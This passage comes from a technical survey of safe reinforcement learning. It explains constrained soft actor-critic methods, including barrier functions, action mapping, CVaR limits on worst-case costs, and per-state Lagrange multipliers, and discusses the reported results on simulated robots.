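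*Guided Safe Exploration* aims to train a student that can eventually work alone, so it keeps the executed actions. It weights each sample by the student's probability of taking that action, divided by the probability under the policy that was in control. An action typical of the guide but not of the student therefore has little influence. The algorithm limits these weights to a fixed range because a few very large ones would make learning unstable. When only the guide collected data, training was safe but the student didn't learn a safe, high-scoring policy.

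### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes a machine slow down before it reaches a boundary. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe. For a vehicle, h could be the distance to an obstacle minus the required clearance. Each action must then satisfy

h(x′) − h(x) ≥ −κ·h(x), with κ between 0 and 1

where x′ is the next state. This means that h may shrink by at most a fraction κ per step. If a vehicle has 1 metre to spare and κ = 0.2, it may use up 0.2 metres in the next step, 0.16 in the one after that, and so on. As long as h starts at zero or above and the inequality holds at every step, h never becomes negative. At κ = 1 the vehicle could use up the whole margin at once. For h to count as a control barrier function, every safe state must have an action that satisfies the inequality.

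*Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (Zhao, Gatsis and Papachristodoulou, 2023) adds this inequality to SAC as a training constraint. The method starts with an approximate model of the machine and learns the model's errors from data. The algorithm takes states from the replay buffer, samples actions from the current policy, predicts the next states and measures how far each one breaks the inequality. A state that satisfies the inequality counts as zero, however wide its margin, so it can't offset a violation elsewhere. An augmented Lagrangian then pushes the average violation toward zero. This average can't be negative, so the multipliers can only rise, as with the zero limit on the electricity feeders.

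A second constraint keeps the machine moving toward its target. Zhao and colleagues define another cost, the distance from the target, and train a critic to estimate its future total. They require this total to shrink by a fixed fraction at each step, which makes it what control engineers call a Lyapunov function. The two constraints can conflict. If an obstacle stands between a wheeled robot and its goal, the robot may get stuck in front of it because one constraint requires it to move forward and the other prevents it from doing so.

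A backup controller takes over in such cases. It tries to satisfy the barrier inequalities with a small change to a preset control signal. If it cannot, slack variables allow it to violate an inequality, subject to a large penalty. The controller can therefore always produce an action, though the action may be unsafe.

Zhao and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot among obstacles and a car that had to keep its distance from the others in a line of five. Over ten seeds, their method earned more reward than CPO and two on-policy Lagrangian methods, and had far fewer violations during training. In the car task, violations per episode quickly fell to zero and stayed there. The early violations occurred because the inequality acts through the actor's training, and the actor starts untrained. The other methods had neither the barrier functions nor the model of the machine, so the comparison mostly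 shows the value of that knowledge. It did not include SAC-Lagrangian.

For many machines, the hard part is finding a valid h. Zhao and colleagues tested only cases in which the control affects h within one step. A car that controls its acceleration doesn't meet this condition if h is simply a distance, because acceleration changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards.

### Letting the policy choose only allowed actions

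Instead of correcting unsafe proposals, an algorithm can give the policy a set of choices that are all safe. In the temperature example, the allowed actions run from −1 to 0.4. The policy can output a number z between −1 and 1, which the controller converts into

a = −0.3 + 0.7z

Every z now has a different effect, so the critic has no flat region. The replay buffer can store z, and the proposed and executed actions match.

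For more complicated limits, Theile and colleagues train a neural network to do the conversion, which they call action mapping. Before the main training, and without moving the machine, the network learns from a feasibility model, a program that checks whether an action is allowed in a given state. The aim is to cover all allowed actions as evenly as possible. SAC or PPO then learns which z to choose. The allowed actions may form separate groups, such as routes to the left and right of an obstacle. The network can put these groups next to each other in z, so sampling from a single bell curve over z can produce both routes.

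In the first test, a simulated arm with seven joints had to reach a target pose among up to 20 obstacles. The feasibility model was exact, and standing still was always safe. Replacing every forbidden action with standing still prevented all violations, but PPO learned almost nothing at first, presumably because the filter replaced most of its proposed actions. Projection and action mapping both learned much faster than plain PPO. Action mapping had fewer violations than projection. With standing still as a fallback, it had no violations and the highest score.

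The second test used SAC and a vehicle that flies at constant speed and can't stop, like a small aircraft. The feasibility model was approximate and covered only about the next two steps.

| Method | Violations | Reaching targets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | Ended every episode | Learned little |
| SAC, redrawing forbidden actions | Ended every episode | Learned little |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Slightly fewer | Learned almost nothing |
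| SAC with projection | Fewer | Much better |
| SAC with action mapping | Fewest | Best |

SAC-Lagrangian faced a harder problem because it had no feasibility model. Each method was also run only three times. The comparison between action mapping and projection is fairer because both used a feasibility model. Projection needed extra distance from obstacles to allow for errors at the boundary. In its faster setup, it took about 8 milliseconds per action, compared with 2.3 for action mapping and 1.3 for plain SAC.

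Action mapping still depends on a good feasibility model, which checked points along each planned path. With only 4 points, action mapping did barely better than plain SAC, while using more than 32 made little difference. The conversion network also makes some mistakes, mostly for values of z that fall between two groups of allowed actions. Theile and colleagues therefore don't claim a guarantee.

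*Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo and colleagues, 2021) replaces the conversion network with geometry, which is possible when the limits have exact formulas. If a point must stay on a circle, for example, it can only move along the tangent, so the policy chooses only how to move in that direction. The same method handles an inequality g(q) ≤ 0 on the joint positions q by adding a variable μ and rewriting the inequality as the equation g(q) + μ²/2 = 0. Because a computer acts in separate time steps, the robot drifts slightly off the constraint surface, and a correction term pulls it back.

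Liu and colleagues tested five learning algorithms on the circle task in simulation. All five learned it with only small violations from the start, and SAC scored highest. The simulated controller had a perfect model of the dynamics. A real robot wouldn't follow its commands exactly, and they warn that such errors could cause hazardous violations.

### After training ends

Operators usually freeze a policy's weights before deploying it. The multiplier λ then has no effect, because it was only a term in the actor's loss. Suppose wear makes the two-speed motor produce 40% more heat at the fast speed. The frozen policy still runs fast a quarter of the time, so the average cost rises from 0.25 to 0.35. If training had continued, λ would have risen until the share of fast steps fell to about 18%. A filter keeps working after training, but wear can also make its model wrong.

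Many controllers also run the policy's mean action instead of sampling one. As with the two-speed motor's most likely action, this can lower or raise the cost, even on the same machine.

In an extreme case, an obstacle is straight ahead. Suppose steering angles between −0.1 and 0.1 lead to a collision, and the bell curve of sampled angles has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 8% of sampled angles then lead to a collision, which would satisfy a limit of 10%, but the mean angle always does. Training will often shift the curve to one side, but a cost limit on sampled actions doesn't require this.

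Zhao and colleagues' method has the same gap because it applies the barrier inequality to sampled actions. In action mapping, the mean of a curve that covers two routes can fall near the dividing line between them, where the conversion network is least reliable. This is less likely after training, when Theile and colleagues' policies had usually settled on one route.

### The multiplier as an input to the policy

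A policy that takes λ as an input can be adjusted after training. *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach. Its version of SAC draws a new λ at random for every training episode and trains the actor to maximise (r − λc)/(1 + λ) for that λ. The resulting single network ranges in behaviour from very cautious to very fast.

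To find the right λ for a cost limit, the algorithm can use binary search, because a higher λ never leads to a higher cost. Let π be the best policy at λ and π′ the best at a higher value λ′. Each is at least as good as the other at its own multiplier:

J_r(π) − λJ_c(π) ≥ J_r(π′) − λJ_c(π′)

J_r(π′) − λ′J_c(π′) ≥ J_r(π) − λ′J_c(π)

Adding the two lines gives (λ′ − λ)(J_c(π) − J_c(π′)) ≥ 0, so J_c(π′) ≤ J_c(π). This argument ignores the entropy bonus and assumes that the network has found the best policy for every λ.

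The search doesn't need test runs, because a cost critic that also takes λ as an input predicts the cost. The algorithm can apply this critic to states from the replay buffer or to states the robot is currently encountering. Lee and colleagues compared the two options after training a simulated robot among eight hazards. With twelve hazards, using current states lowered the cost from 36.6 to 33.2 but also lowered the reward from 13.4 to 11.1. With four hazards, it made the robot less cautious and raised the reward from 24.2 to 25.8.

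They also trained policies in simulation for a Jackal, a four-wheeled robot that had to reach a series of goals while avoiding obstacles and pedestrians. They then ran the policies on the real robot without further training. Each table cell gives the reward, then the cost.

| Method | Crowded simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with a PI-controlled multiplier | 22.3, 83.8 | 26.1, 27.6 |
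| CPO | 20.8, 81.4 | 22.8, 27.5 |
| Off-policy trust-region method | 19.8, 69.8 | 27.4, 17.6 |
| Multiplier as an input | 17.9, 68.4 | 25.0, 3.7 |

On the real robot, the adjustable policy's cost was about a fifth of the next lowest, with a similar reward. However, Lee and colleagues give no error ranges, and the advantage nearly disappeared in the crowded simulation.

Adjustability also makes training less safe. Because λ is random, the robot keeps running unsafe policies even late in training, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The method is therefore better suited to simulators than to learning on a real machine. Its cost critic also can't detect every change. It can respond to more obstacles nearby because they appear in the state. But if the state doesn't include the motor's wear, the critic still predicts the old amount of heat, and the search returns the old λ.

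### Updating the multiplier during operation

Measured costs do reveal that kind of change. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses them to update λ after each episode while the network's weights stay frozen. The policy is a Transformer rather than a SAC actor. This network reads the history of the current deployment and has learned to imitate a teacher that searches for an unknown goal within a cost budget.

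An additional output ĉ(a) predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the controller uses it to reweight the frozen policy:

π_λ(a) ∝ π(a)·exp(−λĉ(a))

If a frozen motor policy chooses fast and slow equally often, and their predicted costs are 1 and 0, then λ = 1.1 reduces the share of fast steps from 50% to 25%. λ starts at zero in each deployment and cannot exceed a fixed maximum. After each episode, ordinary dual ascent adjusts it using the measured cost.

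For a given history, a higher λ never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action. It can still raise the actual cost of an episode, because a different action leads to different states and ĉ predicts cost only one step ahead.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method, A-Lag, on unseen tasks in five simulated environments and compared it with the same kind of Transformer without the reweighting. A-Lag had a lower average cost in all five environments, but a lower final return in four. In a navigation task with a simulated car, the share of episodes over budget fell from about 21% to 16%. With the half-cheetah, the share rose from 12% to 16%, though the average excess was smaller.

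The simulated ant had the largest apparent improvement, with violations falling from 36% of episodes to 18% and the return falling by 18%. Most of this improvement didn't come from the multiplier, because A-Lag's network already had a violation rate of only 21% with λ fixed at zero. Raising λ made violations rarer but larger, increasing the average excess over the budget from 1.56 to 2.23. Across all five environments, the adaptive λ lowered the violation rate compared with the same network at λ = 0.

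Because λ starts at zero, it does not protect against violations in the first episode of a deployment, and violations in all five environments dropped only after that episode. This may be acceptable for a motor that wears out slowly and can run a little hot for a while, but a robot arm working near people would need a filter or a barrier function from its first movement.

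## Limits on the worst outcomes instead of the average, 2021 to 2026

A policy can keep its expected cost within a limit and still exceed that limit in almost every run. Yang and colleagues, who published worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) in 2021, illustrate this with a two-step task. At each step, moving earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, while staying put earns no reward and incurs no cost. The limit on the expected total cost is 1.95.

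Each run costs 0, 1 or 2, so a run exceeds the limit of 1.95 only if it costs 2. If a share p of the runs cost 2, the others cost at most 1 each, and the average cost is at most 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Reward equals cost in this task, so the best policy that keeps the average within the limit has an average cost of exactly 1.95. This requires p ≥ 0.95, which means at least 95% of its runs exceed the limit. The policy that Yang and colleagues discuss moves with probability 0.9 at each step. Its average cost is below the limit, but 81% of its runs still exceed it.

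The excess here is only 0.05 per run, but the danger is greater when most runs incur no cost and a few incur a very high one. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is well within a limit of 25, so dual ascent would lower λ, even though one run in ten incurs four times the limit.

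### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a risk measure widely used in finance, is the average cost over the worst fraction q of runs, where q is called the risk level. At q = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as q shrinks it approaches the worst possible cost. For Tetteh and Fleming's policy, CVaR is 10 at q = 1, 20 at q = 0.5 and 100 at q = 0.1.

A risk-averse version of the CMDP replaces J_c(π) ≤ d with CVaR_q ≤ d, which limits the average cost of the worst fraction q of runs. In the two-step task with q = 0.1, the best policy always moves at one step and moves at the other 9.5% of the time. Among the worst tenth of runs, 95% cost 2 and 5% cost 1, so their average cost is exactly the limit of 1.95. Compared with limiting the average cost of all runs, this reduces the share of runs over the limit from 95% to 9.5% and the average reward from 1.95 to 1.095.

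Measuring CVaR directly takes many complete runs each time the policy changes. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) avoided this by training a critic to predict the distribution of future returns and calculating CVaR from that distribution with a formula. WCSAC uses the same formula for costs.

### Worst-case soft actor-critic

WCSAC keeps SAC-Lagrangian's cost critic, Q_c, and adds a second network that estimates the variance V of the future cost. The future cost is the immediate cost c plus γ times the future cost from the next state, so the target for the variance is

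(c + γQ_c′)² + γ²V′ − Q_c²

where the primes mark estimates for the next state and action. The first two terms give the expected square of the future cost, and subtracting the square of its mean leaves the variance.

If future costs follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), these two numbers determine the CVaR:

Γ = Q_c + (φ(Φ⁻¹(q))/q)·√V

Φ⁻¹(q) is the point with a fraction q of the area under a standard bell curve to its left, and φ is the height of the curve there. Γ is therefore the mean plus about 0.2 standard deviations at q = 0.9, 0.8 at q = 0.5 and 1.755 at q = 0.1.

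Suppose the future cost of an action has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. The average cost over the worst tenth of outcomes is then Γ = 10 + 1.755 × 4, or about 17. With a limit of 15, SAC-Lagrangian would lower λ because the mean is within the limit, but WCSAC raises it because Γ is not. The policy can meet the limit by lowering either the mean to about 8 or the standard deviation to about 2.8.

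Γ replaces Q_c in the actor's loss and in the update for λ. The penalty in the loss becomes λΓ(s, a), and λ rises when the average of Γ over stored states exceeds d. The algorithm is otherwise the same as SAC-Lagrangian, which is the special case q = 1.

Averaging Γ over states can understate the risk, because Γ accounts only for the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. Suppose one starting position in ten always leads to a cost of 100, and the others lead to no cost. The variance is zero at every start, so Γ averages 10, even though the worst tenth of runs cost 100. The formal constraint of Yang and colleagues requires Γ ≤ d at every state, which would rule this policy out, but the update for λ doesn't enforce the constraint at every state.

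### Results on two navigation tasks

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC on two Safety Gym tasks in which a point robot drives to a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a hazard. They trained each method for 3 million steps with three seeds, and set a cost limit of 15 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. They then tested each method 300 times on the task with a fixed layout.

| Method | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst tenth | Return |
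|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, q = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, q = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, q = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on average, but the worst 30 of its 300 runs produced 99% of its cost. The other 270 averaged about 0.1 each. The cost of this worst tenth was 2.5 times that of the worst tenth for SAC without a limit. The 30 runs had a combined cost of about 4,250, and four robots stuck in the hazard for a whole episode would account for most of it. Yang and colleagues saw robots get stuck this way early in training.

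At q = 0.1, WCSAC brought the worst tenth of outcomes just under the limit. The robot kept well away from the hazard, which took more steps, and its return fell to −0.43 because this task subtracts 0.2 for every step. That is still a competent result, since a random policy scored −20.1.

A stricter limit on the mean might have worked as well. Costs in this task can't be negative, so a mean of 1.5 or less guarantees that the worst tenth averages no more than 15. The most cautious WCSAC policy had a mean of 1.4, which meets this limit. Yang and colleagues did not run SAC-Lagrangian with a limit of 1.5, which would have tested whether the variance critic was necessary. Chance may also have played a part, since there were only three seeds. At q = 0.9, Γ adds just 0.2 standard deviations to the mean, yet the mean cost was less than a third of SAC-Lagrangian's.

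In the second task, the goal and hazards move between episodes. All the constrained methods except CPO learned to keep their mean cost within the limit, but Yang and colleagues reported worst-tenth costs only for the fixed layout. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), a version of SAC with a reward penalty performed about as well as WCSAC on the fixed layout.

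### When costs do not follow a bell curve

The costs of SAC-Lagrangian's test runs are far from normally distributed. In simplified form, one run in ten has a cost of 142 and the rest have a cost of zero. The mean is 14.2 and the standard deviation is 42.6, so the Gaussian formula estimates the average cost of the worst tenth as 14.2 + 1.755 × 42.6, or about 89, when it is actually 142.

*Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) gives the highest CVaR that any distribution with a known mean and variance can have. This maximum is the mean plus √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the same factor for a finite set of outcomes. At q = 0.1 the factor is 3, so a mean of 14.2 and a standard deviation of 42.6 give 14.2 + 3 × 42.6 = 142. The simplified runs reach this maximum exactly.

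WCSAC could multiply the standard deviation by 3 instead of 1.755, which would be safe for every shape of distribution as long as both networks were accurate. But for a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the estimate would be 22 instead of 17, and the policy would give up reward unnecessarily. The choice matters more for rarer events, since the two factors for the worst hundredth are about 9.9 and 2.7.

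The Gaussian formula can also overestimate the average cost of the worst runs. If one run in a hundred has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have a cost of zero, the worst tenth averages 100, but the formula gives about 185.

*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) tested the assumption that total costs follow a bell curve, using a toy game about spies. On each mission, a spy can take more risk to gather more information. Over 100 missions, the random costs add up to roughly a bell curve. In a second version, spies who have learned too little after five missions must retire, which splits the total costs into two clusters. With a cost limit on the worst tenth of outcomes, Gaussian WCSAC stayed within the limit in the first version but exceeded it in the second. WCSAC with a quantile critic met the limit in both.

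### Quantile critics

A quantile critic doesn't assume that the cost distribution has any particular shape. Given a state, an action and a level such as 0.9, it predicts the cost that 90% of outcomes stay below. Its training target is c plus γ times a quantile prediction for the next state. At level 0.9, training penalises an estimate that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the estimate settles where about nine targets in ten lie below it.

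Yang and colleagues use an implicit quantile network as the critic. It takes the quantile level as an input, so a single network covers the whole distribution. CVaR is the average of its predictions at levels between 1 − q and 1. For the simplified runs above, a perfect quantile critic predicts 0 up to level 0.9 and 142 beyond it, so it predicts the worst tenth correctly. In practice, the network's training loss is smoothed for small errors, which Yang and colleagues warn may bias the estimates, especially at high levels.

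They compared the two critics on three Safety Gym tasks with ten seeds. These are the results, as mean cost and then return, for the two harder tasks, where the limit was 25:

| Critic | Point robot, reaching goals | Car, pressing buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, q = 1 | 40.4, 23.1 | 65.0, 11.5 |
| Gaussian, q = 0.5 | 37.2, 19.5 | 58.5, 7.1 |
| Quantile, q = 1 | 23.4, 15.5 | 24.0, 1.4 |
| Quantile, q = 0.5 | 20.8, 9.2 | 16.0, 0.6 |

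The quantile critic kept the mean within the limit even at q = 1, where neither version accounts for the tail, so much of its advantage must come from a better estimate of the mean. With the Gaussian critic, λ soon settled at a low value although the real cost was well over the limit. This suggests that the critic underestimated cost, as off-policy critics tend to. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* counters this tendency by discarding the lowest predicted cost quantiles. However, the reward was lower with the quantile critic. The car pressed hardly any buttons, while plain SAC earned a return of 21.4.

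The published costs for the worst half of runs are harder to interpret. For the point robot with a Gaussian critic at q = 0.5, the worst half averaged 38.3 and all runs averaged 37.2. The better half must have averaged about 36, and that is a surprisingly small gap between the halves for a task whose layout changes in every episode.

### Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic

In WCSAC, λ depends on the cost critic, so it stays too low if the critic underestimates the tail of the cost distribution. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) keep a quantile critic in the actor's loss but update λ from measured episode costs, as OmniSafe does. They compare the limit with the CVaR of recent episode costs instead of the mean.

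Suppose the limit is 25, and nine of the last ten episodes had a cost of 10 while the other had a cost of 100. The mean is 19, so ordinary dual ascent lowers λ. At q = 0.5, the risk level that Keswani and colleagues used, the new rule uses the average of the worst half, which is 28, so it raises λ.

The method also trains three pairs of reward critics and adds random noise to every update of their weights, a technique called Langevin dynamics. The noise keeps the critics different from one another and helps them escape solutions that generalise poorly.

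Keswani and colleagues tested the method on six speed-limited robots and four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. For each method, the table gives the number of tasks on which its mean cost met the limit and the number on which it also had the highest return among the methods that met the limit.

| Method | Met the limit | Highest return within the limit |
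|---|---|---|
| Safe Langevin SAC | 10 | 4 |
| WCSAC with a quantile critic | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 with a learned multiplier | 8 | 2 |
| SAC with a PID multiplier | 7 | 3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 6 | 0 |
| TD3 with a PID multiplier | 5 | 1 |

Safe Langevin SAC was the only method to meet the cost limit on every task, but its four highest returns all came from speed-limited robots. On each navigation task, at least one method that constrained only the mean cost met the limit and earned a higher return. The reported costs are means, although Safe Langevin SAC constrains the worst half of outcomes. Its cost for the hopper was 12.5 ± 23.4, which leaves room for much higher costs in the worst cases. In a driving simulator, no method reduced its average cost to the limit of 0.1.

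In the ablations, removing the noise from the reward critics lowered returns and made costs vary more, while adding the same noise to the cost critic made training less stable. At q = 1, the cost was often around or above the limit, and lowering q reduced the average cost with little loss of return. A single pair of reward critics also did well, so the larger number of networks doesn't explain the results. No ablation compares measured costs with the critic's estimate as the signal for λ, so the effect of that change is unknown.

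### Tails that training could not control

Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst tenth of runs directly, using 100 test runs per trained policy and a cost limit of 25. They first tested five standard methods that limit the mean cost, including SAC-Lagrangian, on three navigation tasks. The cost in the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so an ordinary test would have shown they were unsafe.

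Tetteh and Fleming tried two ways of constraining the tail on two of the tasks, updating λ from the worst of the last ten episodes and using quantile critics, but neither solved the problem. As the penalties grew, the point robot's return on the goal task approached zero, while the cost of its worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130.

Speed-limited robots were easier to make safe. A version of SAC with quantile critics and a fixed λ kept the worst tenth of outcomes within the limit for every seed on three of four robots. But on the half-cheetah and the hopper, it was also safe when penalising the mean cost instead of the tail. SAC-Lagrangian also worked on both of these robots, with one seed each, when Tetteh and Fleming trained it with a mean limit of 10 or 5 instead of 25. Gaussian WCSAC, with λ fixed at 5, was safe on two of the four robots, but its return on one of them, the ant,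 was −683.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can often be safe and earn a high reward in the same run. Their half-cheetah stayed within the limit in every test run and still ran well. On a button-pressing task, only 7% of runs stayed within the limit. All the controllable tasks involved speed limits and all the others involved navigation, so some other difference between the two groups could explain the results.

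Caution can also keep a learner from finding a safe solution. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, used a small maze with two routes to the goal. The short one carries a small risk of a very high cost, and the long one has a fixed cost within the limit. WCSAC took neither, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long route and never explored it enough to correct the mistake. Their method found the long route by collecting data with a separate policy that relies on optimistic estimates wherever its critics disagree. Because this policy tries actions whose cost is uncertain, the method can't guarantee safety during training.

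### The data needed to estimate rare costs

A test of 100 runs at 1,000 steps each takes 100,000 steps, and the worst tenth is only ten runs. Getting ten runs from the worst hundredth takes a million steps, as many as Tetteh and Fleming used to train most of their policies. Updating λ from the last ten episodes takes far fewer steps but is very noisy. If 5% of episodes go badly wrong, there is about a 60% chance that the last ten include none of them, in which case λ falls.

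*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) points out that sampling errors can grow when the state has many dimensions. A critic can learn from similar states instead of waiting for complete runs, but its errors matter more when estimating the worst outcomes. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the root-mean-square error over all quantiles is δ, the CVaR estimate for the worst fraction q of outcomes can be wrong by up to δ/√q, which is 3.2δ for the worst tenth and 10δ for the worst hundredth. Lowering the limit by this amount would guarantee safety, but δ is unknown in practice, and they left the limit unchanged.

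### Violations that a CVaR limit permits

Even with perfect estimates, a CVaR limit allows some violations. If 10% of runs or more exceeded d, the worst tenth would average more than d. A limit on the worst tenth therefore keeps the share of violations below 10%, though in the two-step task it can be as high as 9.5%. If costs in the tail follow an exponential distribution, the proof by Keswani and colleagues implies that the share is at most q/e, or 3.7% for the worst tenth.

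The limit doesn't cap the size of a violation either. With a limit of 15 on the average of the worst tenth, one run in 1,000 could spend all of its 1,000 steps in the hazard, because that would add only 10 to the average. A test of 300 runs, the number Yang and colleagues used in 2021, would miss such a run 74% of the time.

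## Constraints that must hold in every state, 2021 to 2026

A CVaR limit makes bad runs less harmful on average but does not rule them out. For collisions, an operator usually wants h(x) ≤ 0 in every state x that the machine visits during any run, where h measures how far the machine is over a limit. Under such a state-wise constraint, an hour of careful driving can't offset a crash. Since 2021, several groups have built such constraints into SAC by replacing the single multiplier λ with a neural network that outputs a separate λ for each state.

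### Safe now and safe later

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At a gap of 30 metres it hasn't hit anything, so it still satisfies the constraint, but even with full braking it will hit the obstacle two seconds later at 10 m/s. At 50 metres it can still stop if it starts braking within half a second.

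Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, call a state infeasible if every policy breaks the constraint from there, and feasible otherwise. The 30-metre state is infeasible, while the 50-metre state is feasible even though a policy that brakes too late will crash from it. Ma and colleagues trained a policy on a similar braking task, using a single multiplier and a constraint on the average over starting states, then tested it from a grid of 10,000 combinations of gap and speed. The states from which the policy stopped in time poorly matched those from which stopping was possible.

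Training cannot make an infeasible state safe, so the controller has to stay out of such states by braking while h is still far from its limit.

### Feasibility functions

A feasibility function F(x) condenses the whole future from state x into one number. It is zero or negative exactly when the policy keeps h ≤ 0 at every later step. One kind is the discounted count of future violations:

F(x) = c(x₀) + γc(x₁) + γ²c(x₂) + …

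where x₀ = x and c is 1 in a state that breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. An ordinary cost critic can learn this. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, uses the worst future value of the constraint instead:

F(x) = the largest of h(x₀), h(x₁), h(x₂), …

The table compares the count and the worst value for the car under full braking, with steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99. The constraint value h is the negative of the gap. For the count, we assume that the run ends at the first collision, and for the worst value, we assume that the car could roll on through the obstacle.

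| Gap at 20 m/s | Outcome | Discounted violations | Worst future h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | Hits at 10 m/s | 0.82 | +10 |
| 39 m | Hits at 3 m/s | 0.71 | +1 |
| 41 m | Stops 1 m short | 0 | −1 |
| 50 m | Stops 10 m short | 0 | −10 |

The count drops abruptly to zero at 40 metres and stays there, so it doesn't show how close a safe car is to the boundary. The worst value does show this, but it requires measuring distance, while the count needs only a collision signal. The count also can't be negative, so dual ascent can raise λ but never lower it, as with the limit of zero on the electricity feeders.

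Hamilton-Jacobi analysis usually looks for the policy with the lowest worst constraint value in each state. The states where this value is zero or less form the viability kernel, the largest region in which the machine can stay safe. Engineers can compute this kernel on a grid for small systems, but the grid becomes too large for most robots, so researchers train a critic instead.

The critic needs a discount factor, because without one the usual convergence argument for the Bellman backup fails. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use a discounted form that also allows for worst-case disturbances. Without the disturbances, and with positive values meaning danger, it is

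F(x) = (1 − γ)·h(x) + γ·max(h(x), F(x′))

Discounting can make an infeasible state look safe. From a gap of 35 metres, the braking car overshoots by 5 metres, so F should be +5. With steps of one second and γ = 0.9, the formula gives −2, because the comfortable gap at the start is weighted too heavily. At γ = 0.99 it gives +4.3, which has the right sign. Rao and colleagues therefore equate the safe region with F ≤ 0 only as γ approaches 1. Their convergence analysis covers finite tables of states, so it doesn't account for a neural network's errors.

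### A multiplier for every state

A cost limit on the average is a single constraint and needs a single multiplier. A state-wise requirement is a separate constraint for every state, so the Lagrangian becomes

L = J_r(π) − E[ λ(x)·F(x) ]

where the expectation is over starting states. Suppose F is −10 in one starting state and +8 in another, and the two are equally likely. The average is −1, so a single multiplier falls even though the second state is unsafe. With separate multipliers, λ falls in the first state and rises in the second.

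A single multiplier can still work if every safe state adds zero to the penalty, as in the barrier-function method of Zhao and colleagues. Under the usual convexity conditions, any λ above the largest state-wise multiplier then gives the same optimal policy. But λ must be large enough for the most difficult state, and that same λ multiplies the actor's penalty wherever the critic mistakes a safe state for an unsafe one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a uniform penalty usually makes a policy too cautious in safe regions while leaving it unsafe near hazards.

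A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so no algorithm can store a multiplier for each. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) instead trained a network to output λ(x), assuming that nearby states need similar multipliers. They used the off-policy algorithm MPO rather than SAC, and their constraint concerned performance. A simulated Minitaur robot had to walk at 0.5 m/s or faster while using as little power as possible. With a single multiplier, the robot alternated during training between walking too slowly and too fast. With a multiplier network, it stayed closer to the target speed and used slightly less power.

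Bohez and colleagues also noted that a fixed bound can't be met in some states. For example, a pendulum that has to swing itself upright can't earn the reward for being upright while it is still swinging up.

#### Feasible actor-critic

Feasible actor-critic brought the multiplier network to SAC and to safety constraints. Its actor loss is the SAC-Lagrangian loss with λ(x) in place of λ, and it trains the multiplier network by gradient ascent on the average of λ(x)·(Q_c(x, a) − d) over stored states. To keep training stable, Ma and colleagues update the multiplier network less often than the policy, and start updating it only when the estimated cost nears the limit.

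They tested it on two Safety Gym tasks, with a limit of 10% on the share of steps that incur a cost. With γ = 0.99, this limit corresponds to a discounted sum of d = 10. The method requires the expected discounted future cost to be at most 10 from every feasible starting state, rather than on average over them, so it still allows some violations. Each table cell gives the return, the share of costly steps, and how many of 100 test episodes exceeded the 10% limit.

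| Method | Point robot, pressing buttons | Car, reaching goals |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible actor-critic | 17.1, 6.4%, 3 | 7.5, 6.1%, 8 |
| CPO | 25.7, 13.2%, 73 | 18.6, 16.7%, 77 |
| TRPO with one multiplier | 18.8, 10.5%, 52 | 12.5, 12.3%, 69 |
| PPO with one multiplier | 20.5, 11.1%, 66 | 11.0, 9.8%, 47 |

The single-multiplier methods ended near the limit on average, so about half of their episodes were over it. Feasible actor-critic made such episodes rare but earned a somewhat lower return. It stayed far below the limit on average, so a single multiplier with a limit of 6% might have done nearly as well. The comparison didn't include SAC with one multiplier, so it doesn't separate the effect of the network from that of SAC. On each of three robots with a speed limit, where safety conflicts less with the task, feasible actor-critic earned the highest return and kept the average speed under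 the limit.

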